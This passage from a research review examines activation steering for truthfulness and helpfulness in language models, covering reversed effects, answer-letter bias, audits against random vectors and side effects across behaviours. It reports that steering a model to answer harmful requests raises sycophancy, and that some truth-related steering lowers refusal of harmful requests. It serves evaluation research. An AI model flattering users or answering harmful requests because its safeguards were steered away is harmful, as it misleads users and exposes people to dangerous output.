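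The full method raised LLaMA-2-7B's win rate from 12.5% to 98.0% and its combined score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA from 19.3% to 98.9%, while reducing unsafe answers from 42.0% to 27.3%. These results give the headline average of 56.5, but each of the three comes from a different pathway's answers. When the model had to produce one answer for all three objectives, the average was 54.6.

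Kashyap and colleagues don't break down the 54.6, but it implies that the win rate plus the truthfulness score minus the unsafe rate is about 164. Neither of the first two can exceed 100, so each must be at least 64, far above its unsteered value. The same reasoning shows that both improved in the other three models. If the scores are taken at face value, this is the only evidence among the four methods here of one system greatly improving both helpfulness and truthfulness.

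There are good reasons to doubt these figures. The human participant in the original TruthfulQA study gave true and informative answers only 87% of the time. Steering LLaMA-2-7B for honesty alone gave a truthfulness score of 37.9%, while steering it for helpfulness alone gave 88.2%, and the paper does not explain why. The improvements were also much smaller in a human study with three raters and 50 samples per objective, where helpfulness rose from 52.0% to 61.3% and truthfulness from 41.3% to 56.0%. The helpfulness gain is less than two standard errors even if all 150 ratings are independent. The truthfulness gain is about 2.6 standard errors in that case, and 1.5 if only the 50 samples are treated as independent.

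### Removing the shared part

Pan and colleagues treat the shared component as a problem. Most of the overlap between their four climate values lay along one direction to which all four contributed about equally. They interpret this direction as a general tendency to be opinionated. Steering along it would make an answer more emphatic without favouring accuracy, justice or any other value.

Their correction uses the inverse of the Gram matrix G, which contains the cosines between the directions. If w lists the wanted changes, the steering coefficients are

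α = G⁻¹w.

When two directions have a cosine of 0.8, changing only the first value by one unit takes 2.78 units of the first direction and −2.22 units of the second. The negative amount cancels the overlap, which would otherwise change the second value too. Changing both values by one unit takes 0.56 units of each direction under the same formula, because the overlap lets each direction contribute to both changes.

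The table sets the judges' verdicts on corrected steering of Llama-3.2-3B beside the uncorrected results given earlier, where 50% means no change.

| Steering | More emphasis on the intended value | More emphasis on the other values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the other values, where emphasis fell by 6.5 points, while emphasis on the intended value rose by only 1.6. If the correction only prevented spillover, the other values should have stayed near 50%. The steered answers had a limit of 256 tokens, so writing more about one value may have left less room for the rest.

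The correction also improved results by 2 to 5 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a Qwen model, and by about 12 points with a new set of directions for medical ethics. On the climate questions, instructing the model to emphasise the value produced a difference of 16.9 points, about the same as corrected steering. Combining the instruction with steering produced a difference of 27.7 points.

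Corrected steering increased the emphasis on accuracy, one of the four values, in 65.0% of comparisons and on the other values in 48.8%. In one example, a question about getting a landlord to install better insulation, the uncorrected answer used cost savings as the argument. The corrected answer included advice to check the attic and measure the insulation's resistance to heat. That advice is more concrete, but the judges assessed emphasis on factual precision, not whether the facts were correct. Pan and colleagues did not steer for helpfulness.

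### When is overlap worth using?

By the same geometry, the more the two directions overlap, the shorter the steering vector needed to improve both objectives. In the simplest first-order model, the shortest vector that raises both scores by one unit has length √(2 / (1 + c)), where c is the cosine between the directions. In Wolf and colleagues' analysis, damage to unrelated answers grows with the square of this length.

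| Cosine | Example | Amount of each direction needed | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | Truthfulness and sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| 0 | Orthogonal directions | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.18 | Truthfulness and rated helpfulness in Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 0.80 | Two of the climate values | 0.56 | 1.11 |

Ma and colleagues measured cosines of 0.11 to 0.19 between truthfulness and rated helpfulness. At those values, the overlap reduces the squared length of the edit by 10% to 16% compared with orthogonal directions, whereas a cosine of 0.80 would reduce it by 44%. Using the overlap should therefore help only slightly for these two properties. Separating the directions is still better when they conflict or when a user wants only one property.

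Overlap can also be useful when two datasets give noisy estimates of the same direction. Suppose the estimates have a cosine of 0.65 with each other and their errors are independent. Each then has a cosine of 0.81 with the true direction, while their average has a cosine of 0.89. Pooling the data would improve the estimate even though the model represents only one property. This would apply to truthfulness and helpfulness if both datasets mainly measured correctness.

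In that case, though, the shared component may only represent general answer quality, since HelpSteer2's annotators rated correct answers as more helpful. Steering along it could raise both average truthfulness and average helpfulness, because good answers tend to be both true and helpful, but it would be little use when the two conflict. If a model stores truth and helpfulness as two separate numbers, the shared direction is (1, 1). A true but unhelpful answer at (1, −1) and a false but helpful one at (−1, 1) both score 0 along it, so the direction cannot distinguish an unhelpful refusal to write the acetaminophen notice from a confident but false version of the notice.

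MSRS may have improved something similarly general. It was trained on attributes such as truthfulness and bias, but it also raised Llama 3's average on six language tests, including sentiment and paraphrase detection, from 72.6% to 76.7%. Jiang and colleagues credit the shared subspace, but plain ReFT, which has no separate shared part, reached 75.7%. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from learning to edit activations, with or without a separate shared subspace.

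Jiang and colleagues also tried to separate helpfulness from coherence. They chose answers with the highest helpfulness ratings and coherence ratings across the full range, then mixed in examples chosen for coherence. Steering still improved helpfulness by 12.5% when 55% of the data came from the coherence set, but the benefit dropped sharply at about 61%. The same approach would be harder for correctness because HelpSteer2 contains few helpful but incorrect answers.

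## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

Many of the joint gains in Ma and colleagues' study are within sampling error, and a larger test could show whether they are real. Even then, an average gain can hide many answers that got worse, and the steering may have changed something other than the property it is named after.

### Effects that reverse between questions

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each testing one behaviour. They took the difference in means from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. For each test question they calculated

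m = (score of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (score of the other answer)

from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. They wrote the training prompts in seven ways, and with each of them steering raised the average m. But m fell on about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

These reversals matter more when steering has two goals. If steering makes truthfulness worse on a third of questions and, independently, makes helpfulness worse on a third, both improve on only 44% of questions and both get worse on 11%. A study could still correctly report that both improved on average.

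Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets where the individual differences in training activations agreed closely with their average, and where the steering direction separated positive from negative examples well. Separation was measured as the distance between the two group means divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. With means of 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a separation of 4 and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a separation of 1 and a lot of overlap. These predictors come from one model and only multiple-choice questions, and in *What Can We Actually Steer?* the distance between the groups did not predict success.

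Collecting more examples does not necessarily prevent reversals, because a vector can be stable and still push many answers the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same experiments, a vector from 150 pairs of examples usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs came from the same 500, which inflates the figure, but the vectors do seem to change little as more pairs are added.

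### Different vectors with similar effects

Braun and colleagues' seven kinds of training prompt produced vectors that worked about equally well, although their cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's output is approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how fast each output score changes with each number in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

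J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. There are infinitely many such vectors, because any multiple of v₀ will do.

The angle between two steering vectors can change while their effects stay the same. Suppose an activation has three numbers and later layers don't use the third. The vectors (1, 0, 0) for truthfulness and (0, 1, 0) for helpfulness are orthogonal. The vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) have the same effects as the first pair, but their cosine is 0.80. Successfully steering both properties with a pair of vectors is therefore no evidence about whether the model represents them together.

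The proof requires directions that have no effect on the output for any prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of these directions from how little the activations vary along them, without measuring J directly. They acknowledge that the directions with little variation may not be the same as those that have no effect on the output.

Their experiments mainly support a weaker claim, that different interventions can get similar scores on a coarse measure. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for five traits, including truthfulness, then added a random orthogonal vector of length 1. This changed a classifier's truthfulness scores by only about 0.09 standard deviations on average, but the classifier judged how truthful the text seemed and did not check facts. The added vectors clearly affected the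 models' output, because the next-token scores changed much more. In Llama, the truthfulness vector moved them by a distance of 206, and adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moved them by another 121. In Qwen, the figures were 113 and 118.

### Steering towards a letter

A steering vector can raise a multiple-choice score by pushing the model towards a letter instead of the answer's meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these effects using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built the vectors with A always meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then tested the same vectors with the letters reassigned. If A now means "expected", a vector for "expected" should push the model towards A if it carries the meaning, but still towards C if it carries the letter.

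The table gives the average shift in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. A shift of 4.63 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by about 100.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
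| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

With the original letters, the vector appears to work very well, but under two of the five rearrangements it pushes the model away from the intended meaning. A small part of the vector, accounting for 15% of its squared length, produced 96% of the shift towards the letters. When Gao and colleagues took the activations before the model had seen the answer options, this shift almost disappeared. Attention-head steering in the style of Inference-Time Intervention also favoured the letters in the three models they tested.

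The result did not hold for every model and dataset. On a dataset of logical relations between sentences, three models followed the letters, but Qwen followed the meaning. On a second dataset of social judgements, the average shift followed the meaning under all five rearrangements. The choice of layer may explain this last result, because Gao and colleagues steered middle layers on that dataset, and on NormBank the preference for letters appeared only in later layers.

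The danger is greatest when each letter always stands for the same label, as it does for these vectors. If the true answer is A in half the test questions and B in the rest, pushing the model towards A cannot raise its accuracy. The multiple-choice gains from MAT-Steer and from Ogasawara and colleagues' method are therefore more trustworthy if the position of the correct answer varied in both training and testing.

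Even when the answer letters are balanced, multiple-choice scores may not predict how a model answers open-ended questions. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both multiple-choice and open-ended answers. The refusal vector greatly increased the preference for refusing in multiple-choice questions but had no clear effect on open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy in multiple-choice questions but increased it in open-ended answers. Human ratings of 180 answers agreed closely with those of the model judges, so poor judging is unlikely to explain the differences between formats.

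### Testing whether an effect is specific

Random vectors are the usual control, but a weak one. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) audited a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and more consistent with the truth. They adjusted the strength of every vector so that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Matching the vectors' lengths would be less fair, because some vectors disturb a model more than others of equal length.

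Luo and colleagues compared the real vector with 320 vectors of each of three kinds. The real vector raised the score for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on average.

| Comparison vectors | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Vectors that beat the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 |
| Built from the same examples with labels swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 |

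Vectors random in all dimensions produced 26% of the real vector's effect on average, perhaps because any disturbance weakens a strong preference for agreeing. Reversing the real vector lowered the score by 3.90, so disturbance cannot explain most of the effect.

The vector failed to beat those with swapped labels in the test that Luo and colleagues had registered in advance (p = 0.016, where they required 0.01). But this comparison is hard to pass because swapping labels can produce vectors close to the original. If every pair of examples differed by (1, 0), for instance, swapping labels at random and rescaling the average to length 1 would give either the original vector, (1, 0), or its reverse, (−1, 0). In the real data, a quarter of the swapped-label vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, and the four that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. The failure therefore doesn't show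 that the vector is unspecific.

The vector also failed a requirement that it do little harm on individual questions. On at least 7 of the 128 test questions, it moved the score by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues had not established how often a good vector would fail this requirement, although vectors for switching from English to French passed the whole test in two models.

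Vectors only weakly aligned with the original could still have a large effect. Those with a cosine of about 0.12 to the original produced 54% of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.30 produced 73%. If the same pattern held for truthfulness and rated helpfulness, even the small cosines that Ma and colleagues measured between them would be compatible with large side effects. The pattern may not hold, because the vectors with these higher cosines also lay mostly in the directions where activations vary most.

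Luo and colleagues then checked whether the vector corrected errors or just opposed the user. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each with its own vector, on 64 facts. Each fact appeared twice, once with a user who was wrong about it and once with a user who was right. They scored the models' preferences between fixed answers in two ways. For both models and both scores, steering favoured the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of these four cases, it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right. Buchan's vector similarly reduced agreement with true statements.

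When people rated open-ended answers to the same prompts, the results differed from what the earlier scores had suggested. DeepSeek had seemed to oppose users indiscriminately, but steering it produced correct answers to 11 more of the 64 facts when the user was wrong and 2 more when the user was right. Qwen's scores had passed both checks in one case, but steering it produced only one more correct answer when the user was wrong and none when the user was right. Nearly all the answers reached the 64-token limit, so longer answers might give different results. Steering did not reliably improve accuracy on 1,024 new fact-checking questions in DeepSeek, Qwen or Gemma 3 27B.

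### Side effects across many behaviours

The SteerCheck audit covers one behaviour in depth. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), first released as SteeringControl, tested side effects more broadly, using 17 datasets on harmful requests, hallucination, bias, reasoning, honesty and factuality, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy. It steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with five methods, two that remove a direction from the activations and three that add one. The targets were answering harmful requests, avoiding hallucination and avoiding bias.

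They call side effects "entanglement" and measure them by

√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

over all datasets outside the target. Squaring removes the sign, so a gain of 10 points counts as much as a loss of 10. High entanglement means that other behaviours changed a lot, for better or worse.

Hallucination was hard to steer. For each method and model, Siu and colleagues divided the improvement in the target by the entanglement, a measure of side effects. For hallucination, this ratio exceeded 1 in only 2 of the 15 combinations, so the side effects were usually larger than the benefit. In the Gemma model, the ratio was negative for four of the five methods. Siu and colleagues interpret a negative ratio as side effects outweighing the improvement, but entanglement can't be negative, so the steering must have made hallucination worse.

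Reducing one kind of hallucination could increase another. Two methods improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about Wikipedia facts by about 50%. One also made the model contradict supplied text more often, while the other reduced these contradictions.

Sycophancy and refusal changed even when steering targeted other behaviors. Models steered to answer harmful requests consistently became more sycophantic, which fits Li, Fastowski and colleagues' finding that sycophancy vectors point away from refusal. Steering Llama not to contradict supplied text made it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even with a method that intervenes only on selected prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar effect from truth steering in a related Llama model, although they used a different direction and method.

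Siu and colleagues normally discarded vectors that changed predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The reasoning score changed by less than 2% on average whichever target they steered, so a study that checked only reasoning would have missed most side effects. The benchmark does not rate how well answers serve ordinary requests, so it cannot detect a loss of rated helpfulness.

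### A test for joint steering

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering works less well as the goal becomes more specific, but it steered one concept at a time. Testing helpfulness and truthfulness together would require a separate design, which could draw on the studies above.

The data should pair every question with four balanced answers, as in the egg example, and the answers should not be labelled with letters. Some questions should include a user's opinion, which is right half the time. Researchers should use a separate set of questions for each step: extracting the vectors, choosing the settings and running the final test. Some of the test questions should come from another source.

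Each condition in the table addresses a different explanation for a joint gain.

| Condition | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| No steering | The starting level of each property |
| Truthfulness vector alone; helpfulness vector alone | Whether one vector already produces both gains |
| Both vectors | The joint effect |
| Both vectors reversed | Whether any strong push has the same effect |
| Random vectors with matched KL divergence | How much of the gain comes from general disturbance |
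| An instruction to be accurate and helpful | Whether steering is better than asking |

A test against B random vectors cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so significance at the 5% level requires at least 19 vectors. The instruction is a strong baseline for steering, as it was for Pan and colleagues' corrected steering.

The models should write complete answers, and raters should see the question as well as the answer. Raters should score truth, informativeness and helpfulness separately, so that a rise in abstentions is not mistaken for a gain in both truthfulness and helpfulness. When a model does the rating, people should check a sample of its ratings for each score. The model judge in Luo and colleagues' study fell far short of the accuracy they required, although Gao and colleagues' judges did well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*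 also has the judge compare two answers to the same prompt, to confirm that the ranking of steering strengths does not depend on the rating scale.

Researchers should test every vector at several strengths, from zero to the point where the text deteriorates. Plotting truthfulness against helpfulness at each strength would show whether both improve over some range. Researchers should pick the best strength before they see the test results, since choosing it afterwards can produce an apparent gain even if steering has no effect. In that case, if a study tries ten strengths on 200 questions and the scores vary independently, the best score will be about 5 points above the true level on average. Real scores at neighbouring strengths are correlated, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

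The analysis should compare steered and unsteered answers to the same questions. If b answers improve and c get worse on a yes-or-no score, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose 12.5% of answers improve and 7.5% get worse, for a net gain of 5 points. Detecting this for one property with 80% probability takes about 630 questions. An unpaired comparison would need nearly 1,500 in each condition if the scores were around 60%.

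A claim of joint improvement requires detecting a gain in both properties. If the two results are independent, an 80% chance of detecting both requires about 820 questions, slightly more than TruthfulQA contains. The study should also report how many questions improved on both properties, on only one and on neither, because gains on different questions can raise the two averages.
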